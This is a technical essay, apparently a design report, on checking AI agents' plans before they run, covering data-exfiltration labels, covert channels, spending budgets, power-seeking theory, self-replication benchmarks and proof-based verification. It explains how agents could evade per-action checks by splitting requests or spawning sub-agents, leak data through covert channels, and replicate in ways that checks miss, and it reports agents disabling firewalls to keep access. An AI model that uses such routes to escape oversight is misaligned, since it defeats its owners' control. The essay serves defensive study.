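When a simulated user was available to approve actions, Flowsh completed more tasks than the fixed allowlists and asked for approval much less often. Anthropic found that its users approved about 93% of such requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. But the simulated user made no mistakes, and Kim and colleagues have not yet tested whether the information Flowsh supplies helps real people make better decisions.

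Without a user, the fixed allowlists allowed more work than Flowsh did. Only one attack got past them, in three runs, and it altered a protected file, so no data escaped. However, every attack that aimed to steal data tried to send it to the attacker's own server. None tried to send it through a permitted site, which is the weakness Anthropic found in its own allowlist.

Flowsh had the most difficulty with tasks that mixed confidential and untrusted data. Without approvals, it completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 6 of 27 runs with this mixture. Some of its labels are stricter than necessary, because opening a file counts as reading all of it. Tasks also took 17% to 34% longer than when everything was permitted.

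The rule in these tests permits a request if the recipient may read the data, or if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent. The second condition is an exception that affects the database move, because it lets an agent that has read only trusted data send a secret anywhere. The exception is reasonable when the danger comes from hostile text, but it offers no protection if the planner makes a mistake or deliberately leaks the data. An owner can remove it, but this leads to more approval requests.

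*APPA* (2026) lets an owner add labels gradually, keeping a record of sources that have none. Its checks are conservative, so any action that passes with incomplete labels would also pass with complete ones. *SPA* (2026) applies flow control to agents that persist from one request to the next.

### Judging a destination by its readers

With reader labels, who can see the data at a destination matters much more than the site's reputation. Anyone can read a public wiki, so only public data may go there. In one Flowsh configuration, Alice's site can receive data that both she and the user may read. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a simpler division for one person's sensitive records, treating every destination except that person and the agent as external.

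The list of readers has to be accurate. A chat channel may gain members after the agent has posted a message, and someone may make a private folder public. Flowsh assigns one label to each site, so it cannot distinguish private projects from public ones on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Kim and colleagues suggest that the credentials in a request could help identify which data the request can reach.

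Sometimes an owner wants to release part of a protected record. Security researchers call this declassification, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that a policy must authorise each release and that the system must still enforce limits on it. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, a separate call to a language model compares the proposed message with the protected records and approves it only if the two are unrelated. This is more flexible than a fixed rule, but it again relies on a judgment that can be wrong.

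### Lampson's confinement problem

These methods all check files, messages or connections that somebody has recognised as ways to communicate. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers what else a program might use. The confinement problem is how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Wrong answers give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

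Lampson divided the possible leaks into three kinds. A program can write to storage that an outsider can read. It can hide information in a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services, although restricting the bill's form would reduce this to a few bits or tens of bits. It can also signal through a covert channel, which is something nobody intended for communication, such as its effect on how busy a shared computer is.

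The public wiki belongs to the first kind. So does an internal software repository that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An owner can deal with such storage by finding it and controlling who can read or write to it.

Covert channels are harder to deal with because they don't appear among a plan's declared connections. Every step in the plan might be permitted, while a side effect of running those steps carries the information. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes this side effect as typically a result of trusted software working properly, so there may be no fault to repair. A designer would have to find every channel in order to close them all, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

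Total isolation would prevent leaks, but Lampson considered it impractical. He proposed letting the customer decide in advance everything an outsider could observe, and making the system enforce that choice. For example, the customer would fix the size of the bill, and the system might slow the program down to hide how much computing it was doing. Since this can be inefficient, he suggested that a customer willing to accept some leakage could instead limit the capacity of the covert channels.

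Capacity is the amount of information that a channel can carry in a given time. If a channel carries at most C bits per second and the program runs for T seconds, then

leakage ≤ C × T.

Suppose the customer table is one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, and the owner has limited a channel to one bit per second. Leaking the whole table would take about 250 years, but leaking a 256-bit secret key would take less than five minutes. Limiting capacity therefore protects large collections of data much better than it protects keys. Keys should stay out of the agent's environment, as they do when Codex works in the cloud.

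The same arithmetic applies to the yes-or-no answers in FIDES. Each answer reveals at most one bit about the hidden text, so a thousand answers could reveal a thousand bits, and an owner may also want to limit how many the planner can request. A limit applies only to channels that someone has identified and measured.

A covert channel is useful only if someone outside is watching for the signal and can interpret it. An agent that emails data to the wrong person by mistake uses an ordinary connection, so checks on declared connections can prevent many accidental leaks. These checks are not guaranteed to stop a planner that is trying to get information out.

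### Copying the data and emailing the sample

The methods give different answers for the two steps of the database move that send data out.

| Method | Step 3: copy the data to the new site | Step 5: email a sample to a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Blocks the copy and prevents the move | Blocks the email |
| Allowlist of domains | Passes, even if the storage belongs to a stranger | Passes if the agent uses the company's own mail server |
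| Reader labels, without the trusted-data exception | Passes only if everyone with access to the new storage may read the table | Blocks the email unless the contractor is a permitted reader |

At step 5, the agent connects only to the company's mail server, which then delivers the message. Checking that connection against an allowlist of domains would not reveal the contractor's address, so the gate has to check the email's recipients. If the owner has labelled the customer table, the sample will keep the label even if the agent turns it into a spreadsheet or removes a few columns. The rule that Kim and colleagues tested would still let the email through if the agent had read only trusted data, so the owner should use the stricter version.

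If the contractor has a good reason to ask for a sample, the owner could approve particular rows and columns for that one address after seeing exactly what the agent will send. OpenAI describes a similar safeguard in *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*. When its assistant is about to pass information from a conversation to a third party, the system either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

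For step 3, the preview should confirm that the new storage belongs to the company's account and is in the region the owner chose, and that only permitted people and programs can read it. The gate should check the access settings again just before copying starts, and the owner should prevent the agent from changing them afterwards. Otherwise, the agent could make a correct copy and then open it to the public.

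The agent can move the customers' records without seeing them. It could start the database's own copying tool and learn only whether the copy matched the original, much as the planner in FIDES works with placeholders. It would then have no sample of the records to put in an email unless it asked for one, and the gate could check that request before releasing any data.

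## Previewing resource acquisition and self-replication

The agent has to rent servers to hold the customer records before it can copy them. Renting is part of the job, so a preview for resource acquisition has to compare what the agent would hold after the next step with what the owner approved, rather than block every gain. For money and computing time, this comparison is mostly arithmetic.

### Keeping a running budget

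Suppose that each server costs $3 an hour and the move takes 72 hours. Forty servers then cost

40 × $3 × 72 = $8,640.

The owner has set a limit of $2,000 per request and a budget of $5,000 for the whole task. One request for all 40 servers would exceed both. If the agent asks for five servers at a time, each request costs $1,080 and stays under the $2,000 limit.

| Request | Cost | Total if approved | $2,000 limit per request | $5,000 budget |
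|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,080 | $1,080 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | $1,080 | $2,160 | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | $1,080 | $3,240 | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | $1,080 | $4,320 | Pass | Pass |
| 5 | $1,080 | $5,400 | Pass | Fail |

Without the budget, all eight requests would pass. The agent might split the order only because the provider accepts small ones, without trying to evade anything, but splitting is also a general way to get around checks on single actions.

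The total has to include money the agent has committed as well as money it has spent, because cloud providers usually send the bill later. Let S be the amount spent, R the amount reserved for earlier approvals, c the highest possible cost of the new request and B the budget. The gate approves the request only if

S + R + c ≤ B,

and it must add c to R in the same operation. Otherwise two requests could arrive together when the total stands at $3,240. Each would appear to bring it to $4,320, and both would pass, for a real total of $5,400. Because c depends on each server's automatic shutdown time, the gate should treat an extension as a new request. It should also take the price from the provider and not from the planner.

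A gate that checks one action at a time would stop this agent after it had rented 20 servers, half the number it needs, and committed $4,320. A preview of the whole plan would show the total cost of $8,640 before the agent rented anything, while the owner could still raise the budget or ask for a cheaper plan.

An agent should share one budget with any sub-agents it starts to do parts of its work. If an agent with $5,000 could start eight sub-agents with $5,000 each, the group could spend $45,000 without any member exceeding its limit. Spending limits matter more as agents gain direct access to money. AISI classified more than 1,000 finance-focused MCP servers and found that a growing share of those published between December 2024 and July 2025 let agents carry out transactions as well as read data.

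### Accounts, keys and permissions

An agent can gain resources without spending money, for example by opening a free trial account, borrowing a machine from another agent or receiving wider access from an administrator. A budget in dollars would not cover these gains, so the owner needs separate limits for accounts, machines and access rights.

One test for resource acquisition compares P, the set of permissions the agent would hold after a step, with A, the set the owner approved. The step passes only if P ⊆ A. This is more informative than counting keys, because a single key can grant access to everything, like the token in the PocketOS incident. P has to include indirect permissions, because an agent that is allowed to create new keys effectively holds every permission it could give to one of them.

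*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that financial companies write down such limits for every agent they deploy. A profile would list the classes of action the agent may and may not take, its tools, its credentials and what other agents may do on its behalf. The company's claim about permitted actions would fail if the agent's access rights allowed anything outside the list, even if the agent had never used them. An owner can check this before the planner proposes anything. The paper is a working draft with no test results, but it points out that teams do not always know what their own agents can access.

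### What a theorem about power can tell a gate

Money, servers and access rights all let an agent do more later. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalize this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by defining power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

They work with Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A reward function R represents a goal by giving every state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Let V*(s) be the most discounted reward that an agent can expect to collect starting from state s. Then

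POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over a range of possible goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent did not choose, and the fraction in front converts the sum back to the scale of a single reward.

Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can stay or move permanently to one other state picks the better of two draws, so its power is 2/3. If it could choose among nine states, its power would be 9/10.

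The central argument relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, and the options after the first include a copy of all the options after the second. For any reward function that makes the second action better, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces another that makes the first action better. So among all the rearrangements of a given set of rewards, at least as many favour the action that leaves more options open as favour the other. Turner and colleagues extend this argument to show that if an agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, and shutdown is a single state with no way out, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

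These theorems cover optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues note that learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complicated environments. "Most" also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas developers try to choose good ones. The paper includes an environment in which gaining power is suboptimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

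The result gives an owner a reason to watch for resource acquisition whatever the agent's goal is, but a gate cannot use it to decide whether a particular request for servers is excessive. Calculating POWER would require listing every state of a company's cloud account, which nobody could do. More power is also not always worse. In Turner and colleagues' example of a robot in a room with a vase, optimal policies tend not to break the vase at once because that would remove options. Similarly, keeping the old customer table for a month leaves more options than deleting it, so a gate that minimised POWER would favour deleting it.

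### Removing tools before the agent chooses

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) replaces this abstract quantity with something a program can list, defining an agent's power in a given state as the set of tools available to it. Most guards act only after the agent proposes an action, but SafeMCP also shortens the list of tools the agent can choose from.

In one example, an agent gains access to an administrator account, which gives it a tool for turning off the firewall. Without intervention, the agent turns the firewall off to keep its access. If that tool is missing from its list of tools, the agent opens only the network ports it needs.

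When the agent requests a tool call, SafeMCP's world model predicts the resulting state and labels it safe, unsafe or critical. A critical state is acceptable in itself but puts a catastrophic action within reach. SafeMCP blocks the call if the predicted state is unsafe. Otherwise the call runs, and SafeMCP withholds from the next list any tool that it expects to lead to an unsafe state. In the idealised version, the agent may use only the tools in

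{a : P(next state is unsafe | current state, a) = 0}.

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to make these predictions and tested it on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 instructions that can lead an agent to cause harm by accident. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Agent model | Safety without SafeMCP | Safety with SafeMCP | Utility without SafeMCP | Utility with SafeMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
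| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Safety improved greatly for all four agents, though the most useful one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lost more than a fifth of its utility. Wang and colleagues also wrote PowerSeeking Bench, a set of 112 prompts that test whether agents escalate their access and then do something hazardous with it. Safety scores on this benchmark with SafeMCP ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 across three agents. On AgentHarm, which mixes harmful and harmless requests, SafeMCP wrongly blocked only about 1% of the harmless ones when GPT-4o was the agent. The harmful-request score rose from 0.19 to 0.26 without the training stage that taught the model how its environment behaves, and to 0.36 without the final stage of reinforcement learning, so reinforcement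 learning mattered more.

The results may not carry over to an owner's system. The training data used tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm, Wang and colleagues built the third benchmark themselves, and all the agents tested are old. The team leaves transfer to new kinds of environments for future work.

SafeMCP is also less of a power limit than its name for the problem suggests. It removes tools that its world model predicts will cause harm, regardless of how much power they confer, so it depends on a forecast, which can be wrong. A list of tools also doesn't show how many times each has been used, so renting a fortieth server looks the same as renting the first. An agent with a shell can do almost anything with that one tool. An owner who uses SafeMCP would still need the running budget.

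### Influence over people

An agent can also gain resources by getting a person to hand them over. In AISI's *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests for the abilities that self-replication requires, models had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. In the database move, the agent might persuade the owner to increase the budget.

Researchers can measure persuasion across a large group. AISI compared people's political attitudes before and after a conversation with a model, and found that larger models changed them more and that training a model specifically to persuade increased the effect further. But a gate can't use an average shift in percentage points to predict what one message will do to one administrator. It also can't look up influence as it would an account balance, and the administrator may act on the conversation weeks later. Ordinary work also involves persuasion.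 An agent that explains why the move needs 40 servers is trying to change the owner's mind, and may be right that the move needs them.

The gate can instead count what people do in response, such as increasing a budget or granting a new permission, each of which has a time and an approver. For large increases, the owner could require confirmation from somebody who has not been talking to the agent and who works from the provider's price list. This person should check the facts independently, because AISI also found that methods that make models more persuasive tend to make them less accurate.

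### What counts as self-replication

Starting another agent is often legitimate. Coding agents hand work to sub-agents, and online services run more copies of their software when traffic rises. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) studies replication in this setting by having agents keep a model's service balanced under a changing load. In a newer version of the test, an automated process periodically scales the service down to reclaim computing resources, which pressures the agent to keep the service running.

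How people read the evidence on self-replication depends on how they define it. AISI wrote in its trends report that there was not yet evidence of models spontaneously attempting to self-replicate. However, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. Models already replicate unprompted if starting an extra copy to keep a service running counts, but a test of this kind may not show replication if the definition requires escaping the owner's control.

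A gate needs a definition that separates these cases by what the agent copies, where the copy runs and who can stop it, because the gate can look up those facts.

Air and colleagues count three components of a copy: the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the harness (the program that connects the model to its tools), and the prompt. Many companies' agents use a model that runs on its developer's computers, so they have no weights to copy. For such an agent, the harness and a key to the developer's service are enough to make a second working agent. A definition that required identical weights would exclude this case, as well as the case where an agent installs a different model and gives it the same instructions.

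A broader, safer rule is that a step falls in the class if it would leave another process running that can call a model and act on the agent's instructions. The owner's approval covers the step only if the process runs on a machine the owner has listed, the number of such processes and how long they run stay within approved limits, and the owner can stop the process through a control that the agent cannot change.

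| Case | Another working agent? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A sub-agent on the owner's platform that ends with the task | Yes | Passes, within the approved number |
| Extra copies of an agent under the owner's scaling rule | Yes | Passes, up to the rule's maximum |
| A stored backup of a model's weights | No, since nothing runs | The egress preview checks the destination |
| The agent program and key in step 4 of the database move | Yes | Fails |
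| A different model with the same instructions on an outside machine | Yes | Fails |
| A script that copies itself but cannot call a model | No | Needs a separate rule |

The last case is plausible, because the programs that Claude agents used against one another in Anthropic's August experiment also copied themselves. An owner could forbid any program that starts copies of itself.

As with dollars in the server problem, the approved number of agents has to be a total for all copies together. If each agent may start two others, there could be 2,047 agents after ten generations, including the original, without any of them exceeding its allowance.

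Whether a developer can stop a copy depends on what the copy needs. If it uses the developer's service, the developer can disable it by cancelling its key. A copy with its own weights needs nothing from outside once it is running, and Air and colleagues point out that a spreading agent can't be contained at a single point because every copy has to be disabled. The gate can't guarantee that somebody will act later, but it can issue only keys that expire, so that a copy that depends on one will stop working even if nobody notices it.

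### Which stages a gate can observe

*SOCK* (2025) gives formal definitions of self-replication and a five-task benchmark that scores a model's ability to do it. RepliBench is more useful for designing a gate because it breaks replication into stages. AISI identified four abilities necessary for replication using a form of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works backwards from a failure to the events it requires. A gate can check for signs of each stage in advance, but each stage also occurs in legitimate work.

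| Stage | Legitimate example | What a gate can check beforehand | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the model's weights | Backing up or updating a model | A command that reads, copies or downloads model files | An agent that needs only a key to a hosted model |
| Obtain money or computing power | Renting servers for a database | Cost, quantity and the account that will own them | Free machines, or access that a person grants |
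| Deploy a copy | Installing software on a new server | The program, the machine and any key it receives | A program that downloads the agent later |
| Keep the copy running | Restarting a service after a crash | Scheduled tasks, restart rules and new access rights | A restart rule inside approved software |

AISI reasons that a model that fails one of the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine them. Similarly, if replication requires every stage, a gate can prevent it by blocking just one, provided the gate covers every route to that stage.

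If a check covers only one stage of self-replication, obtaining the weights is a poor stage to choose. Air and colleagues found that some agents, most often Claude Opus 4.6, downloaded the required weights from a public website instead of copying them from the original machine, so a check for model files leaving the system would have found nothing. Deployment is a better choice because every copy has to be started on some machine, and the owner can decide what may start on the machines the company rents.

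### From component tasks to working copies

RepliBench's original results are now out of date. The best of the seven models tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine families on the hardest versions. The models were good at renting computers from cloud providers, but none could pass the simulated identity check. AISI later reported that on 11 of the 20 families, the best success rate was under 5% in early 2023, and two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models were still worse at deploying copies and keeping them running than at obtaining money and computers.

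In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested the whole process. They told agents to break into a test machine and set up a working model there, and counted a run as a success if the new model answered requests. The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' computers, so they installed an open-weight model from the Qwen family instead.

| Model | Release | Success, excluding refusals | Runs in which the model refused |
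|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 42 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 46 of 82 |

Counting refusals as failures would lower GPT-5.4's success rate to about 15%. But refusals depend on the developer's training, and someone with a copy of an open-weight model may be able to undo that training. One such model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied its own weights in 33% of the runs it did not refuse. In a separate trial, it spread through a chain of three more machines in under three hours, after a single prompt and with no human help.

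The experiment shows what the agents could do when instructed, on test machines that each had one simple flaw and no defences. It doesn't show whether they would do it unprompted. The researchers had turned off command approval in every agent, and no checker examined the installation before it ran, so the results also show what happens without these checks. All the models in the table are older than the current ones.

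*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, is more cautious. It weighs two studies from 2025, finds that they point in opposite directions, and concludes that a substantial gap remains between completing component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints. Neither study had an agent obtain its own resources, evade detection and keep going without help. The experiment by Air and colleagues closes part of the gap by joining the stages, but its agents did not have to pay for computers or hide from anyone.

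Anthropic published newer tests the same month. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from end to end in simplified tests that left out some security steps, and that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could replicate but struggled to complete the entire process. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic thinks small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves on small devices, and that such a replicator would be "challenging to shut down".

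Developers now give replication less weight when deciding whether to release models. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy no longer treats it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay releases. An owner therefore cannot assume that a released model is unable to replicate.

### Recognising a copy among ordinary installations

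An alarm at every stage in the table would interrupt a lot of normal administration. The database move, for example, includes renting servers, installing software and setting it to restart after a crash. A gate that records earlier steps can look for a combination, such as a new server followed by an unfamiliar program and a key to a model service, but a company that hosts AI models for its customers carries out that combination every day.

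For a company of that kind, the gate needs a register of approved agents. Hsu and colleagues describe banks where thousands of employees build agents on a shared platform, and propose that each platform should guarantee a ceiling on what any of its agents can do. The software would make actions above the ceiling unavailable, instead of relying on a written policy, and would keep a permanent record of what each session could reach. An agent created on the platform would inherit the ceiling. The drawback is that a single mistake, such as an overly broad credential template, would give every new agent the same excessive access.

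The database owner's problem is easier, because no part of the move requires a model to run on the new servers. The gate can allow only the database software and the copying tool to start there, identify each by a cryptographic fingerprint of its files, and block connections from those servers to any model service. It does not have to recognise a copy of the agent, which would require working out what an arbitrary program does. If the agent describes its program as a monitoring utility in step 4, the fingerprint will still not match. This check works only if the approved software cannot run other programs. Many databases can run scripts, so the owner has to turn that feature off before the agent receives access.

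The key to the new servers needs a separate check. Even if the agent installs nothing during the move, it or anyone else who obtained the key could return afterward and install something. Copying the database requires a credential, but that credential can belong to the copying tool, work only for the two databases and expire when the 72 hours end.

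## Whether the checks hold against a more capable planner

The fingerprint test for software on the new servers gives the same result however capable the agent that wrote the program is. Other previews rely on a checker that understands the plan, so a planner that knows more than the checker has an advantage, and the size of that advantage depends on the kind of check.

### Limits that do not depend on the planner

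The argument that the checks will hold is simplest when the gate enforces a limit at every step, as with the $5,000 budget for the database move. The running total starts at zero, the gate approves only requests that keep it at or below $5,000, and a refused request leaves it unchanged. The total therefore stays within the limit however many requests the agent makes.

This argument holds no matter how the planner chooses its requests. A far more capable planner might get much more computing out of $5,000 and do more damage with it, but it could not commit $5,001 through the gate. The proof about the lunar robot's irreversible actions has the same form. Both arguments also depend on certain conditions. For the budget, all spending must pass through the gate, the prices must be right, and the agent must be unable to change the limit or the running total.

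### Checking a solution and finding one

Many problems are easier to check than to solve. Finding two primes whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 is correct. If plans were like this, a modest checker could supervise a much stronger planner.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found some support for this in mathematics. Three models wrote 200 step-by-step solutions to recent competition problems, and experts marked all 1,860 steps. Each model then marked its own solutions. On nearly every problem, it marked a larger share of the steps accurately than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker may therefore not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

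However, this standard is easy to meet. A checker that accepts every step agrees with the experts whenever the step is right, so it matches the solver's score without catching any errors. The weaker checkers in the study accepted nearly every step, right or wrong. GPT-5, the best of the 29 checkers, scored 86.5%, which is the average of the share of correct steps it accepted and the share of incorrect steps it rejected.

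Plans also differ from the prime-number problem, where the two primes are themselves the evidence that the answer is right. The claim that a script never deletes the old table covers every way the script might run, and the script does not come with evidence that a checker can confirm in one step. No checker can settle such claims for every possible script, but a planner could be required to supply the evidence.

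### Proof-carrying code

Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described how a computer can safely run a program from a source its owner does not trust. The method has four steps:

1. The owner publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations, the conditions for each one, and what the program may assume when it starts.
2. The producer writes the program and a proof that it follows the policy. This can take as long as necessary and use any method.
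3. The owner's computer works out, from the program it has received, the exact statement that needs a proof. A small checker then confirms that the producer's proof establishes that statement.
4. The program runs as often as the owner likes, with no further checks.

Because the owner's computer derives the statement itself, the producer cannot pass off a valid proof about some other program.

Suppose that a conversion script in the database move may write only to rows 1 to N of the new table. The old table has n rows, and the policy guarantees that n ≤ N. The script converts row i and writes it to row i of the new table, for each i from 1 to n. The planner supplies a hint, which is that i ≥ 1 every time the script starts on a row. The proof then has to establish three statements:

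1 ≥ 1;

if i ≥ 1, i ≤ n and n ≤ N, then 1 ≤ i ≤ N;

if i ≥ 1, then i + 1 ≥ 1.

The hint is therefore true for the first row, every write goes to a permitted row, and the hint stays true for the next row. These statements cover tables of every size, not just the one used in a test run. If the planner changed the script to write to row i + 1, the second statement would have to end with 1 ≤ i + 1 ≤ N. The planner could not prove this because it is false when i and n both equal N.

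Finding such hints is often very difficult, and Necula considered it the main obstacle to producing the proofs. His method leaves that work to the producer. The owner needs to trust only the policy and the checker, whose basic version takes a couple of pages of code. If someone alters the program or the proof on the way, either the checker rejects the program or the program still follows the policy.

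Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already applied the method to programs that run inside the core of an operating system and select which network messages to deliver. Necula reports that these programs ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in a restricted language that the system had to interpret, partly because they needed no checks while running.

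Under this arrangement, extra ability helps the planner find proofs for more of its safe scripts, but it does not help it prove something false. Necula doubted that his way of generating proofs would scale to programs of realistic size and hoped that compilers would produce them instead. In the current plan for the Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann expects AI to do the searching "while the checker stays small and trusted".

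Ammann's plan also covers systems, such as power grids, for which an ordinary proof may be infeasible. An AI system could instead search for a certificate, a mathematical object that guarantees some property and is much easier to check than to find. For example, if a controller halves its error x at every step, x² falls to a quarter of its previous value each time, so x² is a certificate that the error shrinks towards zero. Nobody could write such a formula by hand for a neural network controlling a grid, but an AI system might learn one.

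A proof or certificate covers only what the policy mentions. A conversion script could truncate every customer's name and still have a valid proof that it wrote only to permitted rows.

### Davidad's version for a superintelligence

Davidad's plan divides the work in a similar way. As davidad explained in online comments, the plan would confine a superintelligence and have it propose a much smaller network to carry out the task. People would accept from the superintelligence only an argument that this network, combined with a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, meets a specification. They would settle the specification beforehand, with help from AI assistants that are not smarter than humans, so the superintelligence would have no opportunity to argue about which outcomes are good.

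The proof would put an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. Let p be that probability according to the model, u the limit that the proof establishes, and ε the largest risk that people will accept. The gate approves the plan only if u ≤ ε, so a valid proof guarantees that

p ≤ u ≤ ε.

Suppose people accept a risk of 0.1% and a plan's risk is 0.01%, but the best available proof shows only that the risk is below 2%. The gate would refuse the plan even though it is safe enough. Davidad accepts this kind of failure, which he calls "a flop rather than a foom", where "foom" is slang for an AI whose abilities run out of control.

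In ARIA's interview about the programme's change of direction, he added that a proof checker would be much harder for an AI system to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But he did not expect existing methods of checking models against specifications to scale well. He thought the hardest part would be a framework for modelling the world, and gave the whole plan about a 30% chance of working in time.

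### What the planner may know about the world

The guarantee applies to the model, and the planner may know things about the world that the model leaves out. Let M be the set of everything a plan could do according to the model, R the set of everything it could do in reality, and P the set of outcomes that the rule allows. A proof establishes that M ⊆ P. The owner needs R ⊆ P, which follows if

R ⊆ M,

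meaning that nothing can happen in reality that the model leaves out. A proof checker cannot establish this, because it depends on evidence about the world. For example, the model might treat the database's copying tool as read-only, while the planner has discovered that a rare character in a name makes the tool overwrite the original row. A plan that used the tool could have a valid proof and still destroy data.

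One critic of davidad's plan illustrated this objection with an owner who only wants a screen that reliably shows which program is running on a computer. A planner could falsify the screen by using a zero-day, a software flaw that the makers do not yet know about. Ruling this out seems to require either a model that includes every undiscovered flaw or proofs for all the computer's software and hardware. The critic asked whether a computer with such proofs would cost roughly as much as an ordinary one.

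A defender of the plan replied that the model need not be complete if it could reject any unfamiliar action as a possible attack. The proof would then have to show only that a particular action is very unlikely to exploit a flaw in the computer, not that the computer has no flaws. This amounts to enlarging M until it contains R, which means rejecting more safe plans. The critic agreed that this would be easier, but doubted that anyone would soon manage it for actions that do useful work.

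This caution is practical for the database owner because the move needs only a few familiar commands. But the copying tool in the example is also familiar, and a cautious model would include the tool's flaw only if whoever wrote the model had allowed for the tool to misbehave.

Some evidence suggests that proofs can make real systems more secure. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme in which software with such proofs ran on real machines, including a helicopter, and withstood sustained attacks by testers. However, writing proofs has historically scaled poorly to larger systems. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in commercial use. If they succeed, the database owner might be able to buy a gate that runs on verified software, although the cloud provider's other systems could still contain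 unknown flaws.

Strong conventional security gives less assurance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, without human help, compromised a hardened, simulated company network in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no people or AI systems were responding to the attack, and that a configuration mistake gave the models more access than the testers intended.

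The test shows that the same defences can stop one model and fail against a more capable one. It did not involve a gate or a proof, so it does not measure how well either would work. The configuration mistake also shows how easily R can extend beyond M, because it happened even though specialists had helped to build the network and review its design. A budget limit may hold against any planner in theory, but the software that enforces it could have a flaw that only a very capable planner would find.

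The owner can reduce this risk by comparing the model's predictions with what happens as the plan runs, which Ammann's programme calls run-time monitoring. If the copying tool changes a row in the old table when the model predicted no change, the gate can stop the plan. This is most useful while the agent's steps are still reversible, and it would not help if the first sign of an error in the model was the loss of the only copy.

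### Checkers that are themselves AI models

Checkers that read a plan and judge it do not offer even a conditional guarantee, and the evidence suggests that they miss more errors as planners improve. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one.

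Weak solvers often made obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Strong solvers' wrong answers tended to follow logically from an early mistake, such as an overlooked case, so they looked sound. A better checker gave limited help. GPT-4o had less of an advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B when the solver was strong, because both missed more errors. On hard mathematics problems, the checkers' accuracy levelled off at about 65% as they became more capable, compared with 50% for guessing.

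Zhou and colleagues also found that checkers tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they were given. Checking this way loses much of its advantage over solving, because the checker has to solve the problem too.

These models are all old, and an owner can now use a much better checker. But planners have improved too, and the study suggests that a checker's miss rate depends heavily on which model made the errors. The solvers' mistakes in these tests were unintentional, and a planner that deliberately hid a harmful step might be harder to catch. But a targeted preview involves a narrower question than whether a whole solution is correct, which could make checking easier. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Pandit and colleagues tested this.

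### What repeated attempts do to an imperfect check

A check with a low miss rate can still fail if the planner has many chances to get past it. Suppose that a check passes a fraction m of harmful plans, and that its mistakes on different plans are independent. The probability that at least one of n harmful plans passes is then

1 − (1 − m)^n.

| Miss rate | 3 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
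|---|---|---|---|
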